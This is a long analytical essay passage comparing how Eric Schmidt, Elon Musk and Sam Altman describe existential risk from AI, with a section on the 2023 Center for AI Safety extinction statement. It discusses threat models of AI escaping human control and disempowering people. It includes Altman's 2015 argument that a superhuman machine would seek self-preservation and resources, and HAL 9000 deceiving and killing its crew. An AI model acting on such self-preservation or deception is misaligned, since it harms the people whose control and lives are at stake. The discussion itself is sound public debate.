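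One attraction of her view is that it gives people who worry about present harms, such as surveillance, a reason to cooperate with people who worry about extinction. Critics can reply that it makes the category too wide. Almost any harm from AI might weaken society a little, and if they all count as contributions to existential risk, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to work on. To avoid this, anyone who calls a harm accumulative would need to explain which kind of resilience it reduces, how it interacts with other harms, and why society won't repair the damage in the meantime, since societies have recovered from propaganda, economic depressions and surveillance before. Nobody knows where the threshold of collapse is, so the hypothesis, like many decisive scenarios, would be hard to disprove before it was too late.

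### The case for counting victims

One advantage of Schmidt's usage is that it is easy to understand. A business audience can picture many people dying, but would probably have lost interest during an explanation of humanity's long-term potential.

Schmidt's definition is also tied to specific threats that people can act on. Software companies can search for unknown flaws and fix them before criminals find them. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check what their customers order. Evaluators can test whether a new model helps with cyberattacks or biological attacks. It is much harder to say what test would detect the permanent loss of humanity's potential, or which official would be responsible for preventing it.

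Schmidt's usage also doesn't depend on a theory about the value of the future, unlike Bostrom's ranking of catastrophes, so someone who cares only about people alive today can accept everything Schmidt said in London.

His London examples also don't depend on the disputed claim that machines will develop aims of their own. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, as Al-Sibai reports. LeCun's objection applies to the danger Schmidt described at the Axios summit, but it applies less to a terrorist using a capable tool, because the terrorist supplies the aims.

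These are good reasons to worry about mass-casualty misuse, but weaker reasons to call it "existential". Brian Mullins, the head of the AI company Mind Foundry, told Verdict after the London speech that the level of "hyperbole" about AI was leading to "irrational and unproductive discourse". He didn't say what was wrong with either of Schmidt's examples, and his complaint has little substance. But many listeners take "existential" to mean the end of humanity, which makes it easy to accuse a speaker of hyperbole even when the warning is about something smaller and more likely. Two people can also agree that AI poses an existential risk when one is thinking of Event A and the other of Event B.

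Schmidt later used a better term, "extreme risk", on the BBC in 2025. It is just as plain and makes no claim about whether humanity could recover. If it were defined with a minimum death toll, such as ten million, it would also exclude road accidents.

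## Elon Musk's estimates of the chance of annihilation

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has gone further than Schmidt by giving a number. Since 2024 he has repeatedly put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% to 20%, though the disaster he describes varies from one occasion to the next.

His warnings began a decade earlier. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He added that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) used as a headline nearly twelve years later. He was thinking of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but can't. So Musk feared loss of control from the start, whereas Schmidt began with misuse.

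In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He said that car crashes and faulty drugs harm some individuals but not society as a whole. His contrast is close to the academic distinction between existential risks and ordinary ones, although civilization could end without humans dying out. He asked the governors to regulate AI before a disaster, arguing that regulators usually act only after one.

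In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

### One number, several outcomes

| Date | Venue | Musk's figure | Outcome |
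|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit | 10–20% | AI "will end humanity" |
| October 2024 | Investment conference, Riyadh | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" |
| March 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | 10–20%, in five to ten years | "killer robots annihilating humanity" (Cruz's words) |
| July 2026 | The Economist | "not zero" | "risk associated with AI and robots" |
| July 2026 | The Economist | no figure, but more likely than not | humans no longer in control in ten years |

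Musk didn't explain how he reached the first estimate, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*. The Riyadh figure comes from *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* quotes his answer in the Cruz interview as "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent". The Singju Post's transcript garbles that answer but includes his next remark, that the glass is "80 to 90% full", which implies the same range.

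These outcomes are not equally likely. If killer robots annihilate humanity within ten years, AI has ended humanity, and if AI has ended humanity, it has gone bad. But AI could go bad without ending humanity, for example by helping a dictator stay in power forever, and it could end humanity through an engineered virus instead of robots, or after 2035. The chance of killer robots annihilating humanity by 2035 should therefore be the smallest of the three, and the chance of AI going bad the largest. All three could be 10–20% only if nearly every bad outcome consisted of robots killing everyone soon. More likely, Musk has a general level of worry that he expresses as 10–20% however the question is put.

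His remark about the glass has a similar problem. He told Cruz that the other 80% was "extreme prosperity for all", which excludes a war that half of humanity survives, or AI that is merely disappointing.

The last two rows come from The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), which appeared on 23 July. The interviewer, editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminds Musk of the 10–20% figure he gave Cruz and asks if he has changed his mind. He replies that the risk is "not zero" and that he has decided "to look on the bright side". When she asks again whether the figure still stands, he answers that "in the long run, we're all dead" and talks about the eventual cooling of the universe.

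Musk neither repeated the estimate nor withdrew it, but several people have credited him with repeating it. The Hong Kong technology commentator Francis Fong wrote that Musk had given a 10 to 20 percent chance of annihilation in the interview. A summary on the website CEOInterviews.AI, headed *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), also says he maintained the figure, although in the transcript directly below it, only the interviewer mentions it. In September 2026 Cruz quoted the old number on the television programme The View, and TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) gives "Holy crap!!!" as his reaction to it.

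Musk was much clearer about whether humans would stay in control. He expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. When asked whether humans would still be in charge in ten years, he said it was "unlikely", because the gap between AI and people would be greater than the gap between people and chimpanzees. He considers disempowerment more likely than not, but puts the chance of annihilation at 10–20% at most.

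### What he said under oath

Musk also testified about extinction in court in Oakland, California, in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had helped found and accused of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Roytburg (2026) reports in Fortune that he told the jury AI "could kill us all", and gave *The Terminator* as an example of a bad outcome and *Star Trek* as an example of a good one. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reports the same words.

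Musk traced OpenAI's origins to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of machines. Greaves and Torres have a similar disagreement over whether it would be a catastrophe for intelligent machines to replace us, and Musk plainly thinks it would be.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, cut the subject short. "They got it. It's enough," she said of the jury, according to SFist (2026). The testimony is some evidence that Musk sincerely believes in the danger, but it does not support the percentage, since "could" is compatible with a chance far below 10%. He also had a reason to stress the danger in court, because the more dangerous AI is, the worse it looks for OpenAI to have loosened its commitment to the public good.

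### Expected deaths

If the 10–20% refers to human extinction, anyone can convert it into a number of expected deaths by multiplying it by the world's population:

0.10 × 8.2 billion = 0.82 billion

0.20 × 8.2 billion = 1.64 billion

About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade. If Musk's answer to Cruz was right, AI was more likely to kill the average person over the following ten years than all other causes of death combined.

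The average of 0.82 billion deaths helps show that a 10% risk is not small, but it is not a possible outcome in this scenario. AI either kills nobody, which has a probability of 80–90%, or kills all 8.2 billion people.

A disaster certain to kill 820 million people would have the same expected deaths as a 10% chance of extinction, but it would leave 7.38 billion people to rebuild and learn how to prevent another one. Governments could also prepare for it by storing food and medicine for the survivors, whereas only prevention helps against extinction. People who follow Parfit would consider the 10% chance of extinction far worse than the certain disaster, while someone who counts only people now alive might think them about equally bad.

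The calculation doesn't work for the Riyadh figure, because "goes bad" doesn't specify a number of deaths. As an illustration, a 15% chance of things going bad could consist of a 5% chance of extinction, a 5% chance of a disaster that kills one billion people, and a 5% chance that humans permanently lose control without anyone dying. Expected deaths would then be 0.46 billion (0.41 billion from extinction and 0.05 billion from the disaster), compared with 1.23 billion if the whole 15% were extinction.

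### Does the likely good outcome outweigh the bad one?

Musk said in March 2024 that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". In July 2026, he told The Economist that even if there were a stop button for AI, using it would probably be a mistake, because "the most likely outcome is incredible abundance for all".

A gamble is not worth taking just because its most likely outcome is good. The most likely outcome of Russian roulette is that nothing happens. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how good the good outcome is, how bad the bad one is, and what would happen without the gamble.

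There is a better version of Musk's argument. Let people's lives without advanced AI have a value of 1, extinction a value of 0, and life with abundant AI a value of 1 + *g*, where *g* is the improvement. If *p* is the chance of extinction, the gamble is better on average when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *g*) > 1, which means *g* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

AI would need to make lives 25% better to offset a 20% risk of annihilation, or 11% better to offset a 10% risk. Musk expects robots to give people anything they can think of, and AI might cure most diseases, so 25% is a modest requirement. His claim is stronger than it first appears for someone who cares only about people alive today and is willing to take a gamble based on its average outcome.

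The calculation's weak point is that it compares building advanced AI now with never building it. People could also build it later, after more research on how to control it, and still get most of the benefits. Some people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime. But even if AI would have prevented every death in the world from its first day, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, while reducing the risk of extinction from 20% to 19% would save 82 million lives on average. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger. Nobody knows whether a year of research would reduce the risk by that much, but anyone who believes the risk is as high as 20% has a strong reason to find out.

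Musk's argument also assumes that some people may accept the risk on behalf of everybody else. Minton Beddoes asked him whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied. A year earlier, he had said he would want to be around to see what AI does even if it turns out badly (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He is free to accept that risk for himself, as an astronaut does, but most of the 8.2 billion people who would share the risk from AI haven't been asked.

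Governments impose some risks on people without asking each of them, for instance when they license a power station. But they normally require the odds of death to be far lower than one in ten, voters can replace them, and victims who survive can claim compensation. None of these protections applies when a handful of companies take a 10–20% risk of extinction. People who would have had good lives without AI have the least to gain from that risk and as much to lose as anyone.

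The two mistakes also differ in whether people can correct them. If humanity waits and the danger turns out to be imaginary, it can start building the next year, but it can't recover from going ahead if everyone dies. Loss of control may be just as permanent, since the chimpanzees in Musk's analogy have no way to take the planet back from humans.

Musk expects humans to lose control even if things go well. In an October 2026 conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he compared people under superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which the AI would observe from a distance without bothering to rule. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared people would become AI's pet Labradors at best, he replied, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." The 80–90% chance he gives to good outcomes therefore consists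 largely of futures in which people are comfortable but powerless, some of which could be existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense.

Critics also dispute the prospect of abundance. The Economist's *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?* (2026) objects that raw materials and energy are finite, and that Musk says little about the political upheaval on the way to his utopia or why authoritarians with powerful AI would give up power. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, is equally sceptical of his utopia and of exact odds of doom, according to Fortune (2026).

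### Warning about AI while building it

Musk's companies develop both of the technologies he warns about, AI and humanoid robots. xAI, now part of SpaceX, builds the Grok models, and Tesla is working on a robot called Optimus. Musk wants Optimus to provide 80% of Tesla's value, though Fortune (2026) notes repeated production delays. When he gave the Riyadh estimate, xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

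The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI is almost certain to end in disaster, told Business Insider in 2024 that he did not see why Musk would pursue the technology. He argued that building it before competitors does not help, because "uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad, no matter who makes it". This is a good reply to anyone who only wants to be first, but it is weaker if one developer is more likely than the others to keep its system under control, or at least to give it decent values.

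Musk's main answer is that nobody can stop AI. In The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025), he says he would slow AI and robotics down if he could, but he can't. He told Isaacson that he had never denied the existential risk, and that the choice was between being a spectator and a participant, who might at least be able to correct the technology's course.

This fits poorly with his other argument, that the benefits outweigh the risk, because if nobody can stop AI, it makes no difference whether people want it to go ahead. He also went from wanting to slow AI down in December 2025 to doubting in July 2026 that he would press a stop button. The Economist says he gives no new evidence for his brighter outlook and calls his fatalism "a counsel of despair", which could discourage others from trying to reduce the danger. In *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for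 humanity*, the magazine adds that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests more kindly that Musk thinks about existential risk in ways that let him sleep at night. Mowshowitz may well be right, since Musk told an interviewer in 2017 that he was driven by wanting "to be able to think about the future, and feel good about that" (The Singju Post's transcript).

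Musk's own record is the best evidence against joining in AI development. He says he helped create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Some of its staff then left to found Anthropic, which he now considers the leader in AI. Musk has since started another AI company himself. He concedes that his actions "have really accelerated AI", though he didn't intend this. He concludes that all roads lead to acceleration, but one could as easily conclude that starting another AI company to make AI safer tends to backfire.

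Musk tried to stop his trial from examining whether xAI has been more careful than its rivals, but he failed, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which several large AI companies share information about threats.

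Taking part in AI development gives Musk some influence. In July 2026 he proposed that the leading companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's new models for a week or two before release and alert governments if a developer ignored a serious danger. He had already discussed this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in a meeting that an outsider would have had more trouble getting. Rivals have the skill to find problems and a motive to report them. But they also share an interest in keeping regulators away, and a test just before release comes too late for a model that causes harm during development.

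Musk also argues that his AI will be safe because it will seek the truth. He told The Economist that an AI should be "maximally truth-seeking" and curious, and that such an AI would "foster humanity". He illustrated part of this reasoning to Isaacson with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it resolves the conflict by delivering them dead. Musk infers that training a model to accept contradictions is dangerous. He expects a curious AI to find human civilization too interesting to destroy.

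The danger lies mostly in an AI's goals, while the lesson from HAL, though sensible, concerns its beliefs. Accurate beliefs can serve harmful goals, as when a poisoner knows toxicology well. Musk does say that the AI should also care about humanity, which would help a great deal, but truth-seeking doesn't produce that care by itself. Curiosity is weak protection too. Biologists are curious about mice and dissect them, and an AI could satisfy its interest in people by keeping a few thousand of us. Humans find chimpanzees fascinating and have set up reserves for them, but chimpanzees are still endangered, largely because people hunt them and want their forests for other purposes.

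## Sam Altman's warnings from 2015 to 2026

Musk used one number for the risk of several different disasters. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with him in 2015 and now runs it, gives no number in his best-known warnings. In 2015 he warned of human extinction, but in 2026 he has talked mostly about people losing control of AI and about a small group using AI to control everyone else.

| Date | Occasion | Harm Altman named |
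|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Blog post | Extinction |
| Early 2023 | Interview with StrictlyVC | "Lights-out for all of us"; sooner, "accidental misuse" |
| May 2023 | US Senate hearing | "Significant harm to the world"; lost jobs; manipulated elections |
| June 2025 | "The Gentle Singularity" | Lost jobs |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi | Totalitarian control; lost jobs |
| Spring 2026 | Interviews and posts | Misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks; concentrated power |
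| September 2026 | Posts on X; UN Security Council | Loss of control; concentrated power; misuse |
| November 2026 | OpenAI statement | Loss of control |

### The 2015 warnings

Altman's most direct warning is *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which he posted before OpenAI existed. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but he ranked AI above it because a virus was unlikely to kill every human. He was therefore ranking threats by whether they could cause extinction, which a definition based on the number of deaths would not capture.

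The machine Altman described could threaten people without hating them, because it would pursue some other goal and most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without ill will towards the bacteria. He also expected self-preservation to be a useful step towards many goals, and he had learned as a student that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. His argument resembles Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that turns the solar system into computing hardware, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book on the subject. He wouldn't say whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred.

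Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, quotes a shorter remark by Altman, that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though some great companies would appear before then. Shin thinks Altman was at least partly joking. The remark is consistent with the blog post but adds no evidence for it.

When OpenAI started in December 2015, an interviewer asked Altman and Musk whether sharing powerful AI with everyone would also give it to "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs would probably be able to stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than anything else, which might go "off the rails" or fall into Dr. Evil's hands. He would stress the same two dangers in 2026. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) includes the exchange and criticizes both founders for talking about who would "use"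 such an AI "as if it were a microwave". Altman's own blog post supports this criticism, because it describes an indifferent machine that has no user.

### "Lights out" and the Senate hearing

In early 2023, Altman told StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital, that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us", by which he seems to have meant extinction. But Shin reports that he was more worried in the short term about "an accidental misuse case", presumably meaning people doing serious damage with AI by mistake. In February he wrote that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with goals its makers didn't intend, "could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in the technology could do the same.

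On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the continued existence of humanity and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on" jobs. Blumenthal said this was his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was.

The blog post was clearly not about jobs, but instead of correcting him, Altman said that AI would automate some jobs entirely and create better ones, and that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Another witness, the scientist and AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus, then said he doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

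Blumenthal gave Altman another chance to answer. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman said his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen "in a lot of different ways" and was why he and his colleagues had started the company.

"Significant harm to the world" could mean extinction, but it could also mean a bad recession. A senator who knew only the testimony would not have learned that Altman had once thought AI was probably the greatest threat to human survival. Two weeks later, he signed the public statement on extinction risk, so he still held that view or was at least willing to endorse something like it.

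When another senator asked about elections, Altman called the power of AI models to manipulate people one of his "areas of greatest concern". In other interviews from this period, collected by Shin, he said he was frightened of AI that could design new pathogens or hack into computers. He also feared disinformation and economic shocks on a scale nobody was prepared for, and noted that neither would require superintelligence.

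### From extinction to control

"The Gentle Singularity", an essay Altman published in June 2025, is much calmer. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as writing that humanity was "past the event horizon", but that "the singularity happens bit by bit". *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s* (Jackson, 2025) describes the harm in the essay as economic, with whole classes of jobs disappearing. In 2015 Altman had warned that progress might suddenly "go vertical", but he also thought it might be so gradual that people would barely notice. Gradual change isn't necessarily safe. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose control because each step is small.

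At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*). He said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI, and suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*). Reuters put his warning about unemployment in its headline (*Altman warns of job losses, hails India's influence at AI summit*, 2026). But he connected safety with a political danger, totalitarian control, and called spreading AI widely a protection against it and the only fair and safe path (Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth*, 2026).

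That spring he also warned of a major cyberattack and of biological threats, kinds of misuse he had mentioned in 2023. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April, he wrote that a good outcome was "not guaranteed" and described an alternative in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and hold power over everyone else. He returned to the question of control in August, telling the podcaster David Senra that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026)).

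In mid-September, days after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had drawn attention to AI risk, Altman wrote on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. Humans could lose control of AI, which he called unacceptable because "we are unapologetically on Team Humanity", or one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. Scribner (2026) reports in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* that Altman saw a "narrow middle path" between the two.

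The path is narrow because the obvious remedies conflict. Restricting powerful AI to a few well-guarded laboratories leaves fewer people able to release a dangerous system, but it gives those laboratories enormous power. If everyone has powerful AI, nobody dominates, but a single careless or malicious person might cause a disaster. In 2015 Altman firmly favored having many AIs, but by 2026 he no longer treated that as a sufficient answer.

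He also said that AI development should not stop, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026)). This commits OpenAI to very little, since any safety test makes development slower than it could be. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* that OpenAI had begun writing safety cases, explicit arguments that something is safe enough, before training runs it expected to increase capability significantly. Altman said that older company policies had focused on the release of finished models and neglected what happens during development.

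On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Taken literally, this would rule out building superintelligence, because nobody can reduce the chance of catastrophe to zero. He and the other technology leaders at the session warned about loss of control and about AI in the wrong hands, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

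Altman gave his strongest warning on 30 November, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than let it take control of the future away from people. They proposed that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that a laboratory show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

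The harm in the November statement is disempowerment, which is broader than the harm in the 2015 post in one way and narrower in another. People could lose control of their future without anyone dying, and Altman now rejects that outcome too. But disempowerment would not cover an engineered pandemic that killed most of humanity and left the survivors in charge.

### Belief, audience or business

Altman may simply have changed his mind. In 2015 he was guessing about machines that didn't exist yet, and he has since watched hundreds of millions of people use AI. His own remarks suggest this explanation. He told the Senate that GPT-4 was a tool, and in 2025 he wrote that approaching superintelligence was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* finds his language even softer in the principles of April 2026.

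A larger change is in Altman's view of whether AI development can be stopped. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that it "probably cannot be stopped" and that superhuman AI would happen unless we destroyed ourselves first. If so, there is no point in saying you would rather never build it, because somebody else will. The November 2026 statement makes sense only if he now thinks the leading laboratories could agree to hold back.

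But his list of dangers changed much less than his choice of which to mention. He warned of both runaway AI and people using AI maliciously in December 2015, February 2023 and September 2026. This suggests he was adapting to his audience, and the Senate hearing is the best example. He spoke of "lights-out" to a newsletter for people in venture capital, and then of "significant harm" to people who could regulate his company, even after one of them had read his stronger words aloud. In his defence, Blumenthal had steered him towards the subject of jobs, he had been using similarly vague wording since February, and the 2015 post was still public. He told the senators that "we have tried to be very clear about the magnitude of the risks", but he was not clear about it that day.

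Some of the variation also comes from the questions he was asked. A person can consistently think that extinction is the worst possible outcome, that a cyberattack is the most urgent danger and that job losses are the most certain one. Altman himself distinguished the worst case from the nearest danger in the StrictlyVC interview.

The evidence that business influenced Altman's warnings is strongest on regulation. He wrote the 2015 blog post before he had an AI company. At the 2023 hearing, he supported independent audits of AI models and called publishing the results a "great" idea. At a later hearing, on competitiveness, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to a summary quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". By February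 2026, while OpenAI was raising money, he was calling urgently for regulation. When he proposed a "New Deal" for the age of superintelligence in April, critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*).

No theory about what Altman believes explains this sequence well. If the danger justified audits in 2023, it is hard to see why more powerful models would need less vetting. Competition explains the middle of the sequence better, since a rule that slows American companies costs OpenAI money. It explains the end less well, because OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost" in its own words. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have done something that hurt its competitive position less. But Altman's stated reason for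 accepting the competitive disadvantage was partly about reputation. He wanted to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Probably all three causes played a part. Altman seems to have kept roughly the same fears throughout, emphasized different ones to different audiences, and changed his position on regulation as OpenAI's circumstances changed. His promise never to build an uncontrollable superintelligence could reflect a real change of belief, but it has not required him to give anything up so far. It will be easier to judge once an agreed limit stops OpenAI from training a model it wants to train.

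### Would merging with machines count as extinction?

When Altman warns about extinction, he leaves open what he wants to survive. In *The Merge*, he predicted that humans would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants" and saw two possibilities. Humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away as a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.) Or they could merge with the machines, which he called "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better if everyone were on one team.

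Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* attacks this best case. It argues that a superintelligence can't become a biological human, so humans can form one team with it only by becoming digital themselves. Digital minds would be a different species from *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would disappear whether the AI killed everyone or everyone merged with it. The article therefore argues that Altman's plan for avoiding extinction would also cause it, and calls his view "pro-extinctionist". It also predicts that most people would refuse to become software, and that the billionaires who control the technology would exclude most of those who agreed.

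This overstates what Altman has said. He wrote that a merge could mean electrodes in the brain, or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". The writer dismisses the chatbot as no true merge, which is fair, but doesn't address the electrodes. A person with an implant is still a member of *Homo sapiens* and can have ordinary human children. Altman did tell The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and he later signed up with a company that hoped to digitise it after his death. But he called uploading "the full-on-crazy version of the merge", so it was only the extreme case. The writer also attributes to Altman the claim that people who decline to merge will be enslaved, but in the quoted words he was describing what might happen between humanity and AI if there were no merge at all.

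The argument is much stronger if limited to uploading. If every living person became software and no biological humans remained, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. Whether humanity would be extinct depends on what "humanity" means. Bostrom's broad sense, Earth-originating intelligent life, could include the uploaded minds. Altman also seems to use a broad sense when he calls the products of a merge "our own descendants", but he doesn't extend it to every intelligent machine. In 2015 he wrote that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away", and that although this might be evolution working as designed, he felt we should fight it. He therefore sees being replaced by AI as a disaster but merging with it as a possible success.

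A defender of merging can reply that voluntary change is not death. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* describes the fusion of people and machines as a possible next stage of human evolution that may help humans keep their grasp on the world. People change enormously between the ages of five and fifty without dying. If someone's memories, character and consciousness continued in a computer, and the person had chosen this, it is hard to say who has been harmed. The end of the species would then resemble Parfit's story of people who choose thousand-year lives over having children.

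This reply depends on the upload being the same person. A scan of Altman's dead brain might produce a mind that remembers being Altman and believes it is him, even though he has died and the mind is only a copy. Philosophers disagree about this, and an experiment could not easily settle it, because the upload would report having survived in either case. The uploaded minds might also not be conscious at all. Then everyone would have died and no conscious mind would remain, and Bostrom would have as much reason as the Truthdig writer to call it a catastrophe.

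The choice to merge with AI would also have to be free, which is doubtful given Altman's own argument that the alternative is conflict with a more capable species. Someone who merges because they expect to be crushed otherwise consents only in the sense that a robbery victim consents to hand over a wallet. Milder pressure could have a similar effect, for example if employers stopped hiring people without implants.

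A truly voluntary merge would probably not cause extinction anyway. Suppose six billion people upload themselves and 2.2 billion refuse. *Homo sapiens* survives with about as many members as it had in the 1940s. The species would end only if the people who refused later died out, and whether the reply still works would depend on why they did. It works if they gradually chose to upload too. But if the merged minds took their land and food, then the merged minds killed them, and it is no defence that others had changed voluntarily.

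Altman's recent statements are in tension with *The Merge*. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them", which The Nation (2026) contrasted with the older essay. He could answer that a merge elevates people and replaces nobody. But ambiguity about who counts as human also affects his November proposal. He said in a post quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that the limits on superintelligence relative to people could rise "as human capabilities grow". In January, OpenAI had led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own company for connecting brains to computers, according to the blogger dataojitori's *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026). If people with implants count towards human capabilities, the limits could rise for everybody because a few people had upgraded themselves.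 If uploaded minds count too, a world run entirely by software could satisfy the demand that people remain in control.

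## The 2023 statement on extinction risk and the dispute over its purpose

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It places this risk beside other dangers to whole societies, "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman signed it two weeks after he told the Senate about "significant harm to the world". The statement concerns only extinction, so it is narrower than a warning about existential risk in the academic sense.

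David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea for the one-sentence statement. He has since told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely. It then reached the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed it, as Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

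More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. They included Altman and the heads of two rival companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who worked for Meta, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader of Meta did. Other signatories include Bill Gates, a US congressman, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two climate scholars, a former head of disarmament at the UN and two co-founders of Musk's xAI. Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk, also signed.

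The organisers kept the sentence short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else would sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that they had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would dilute the message. The pause letter that Musk signed in March 2023 had made a specific demand and lost signatures as a result. Hinton refused to sign it because he thought people in China would keep working on AI even if Americans stopped (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). He could sign the May sentence because it did not ask anyone to stop.

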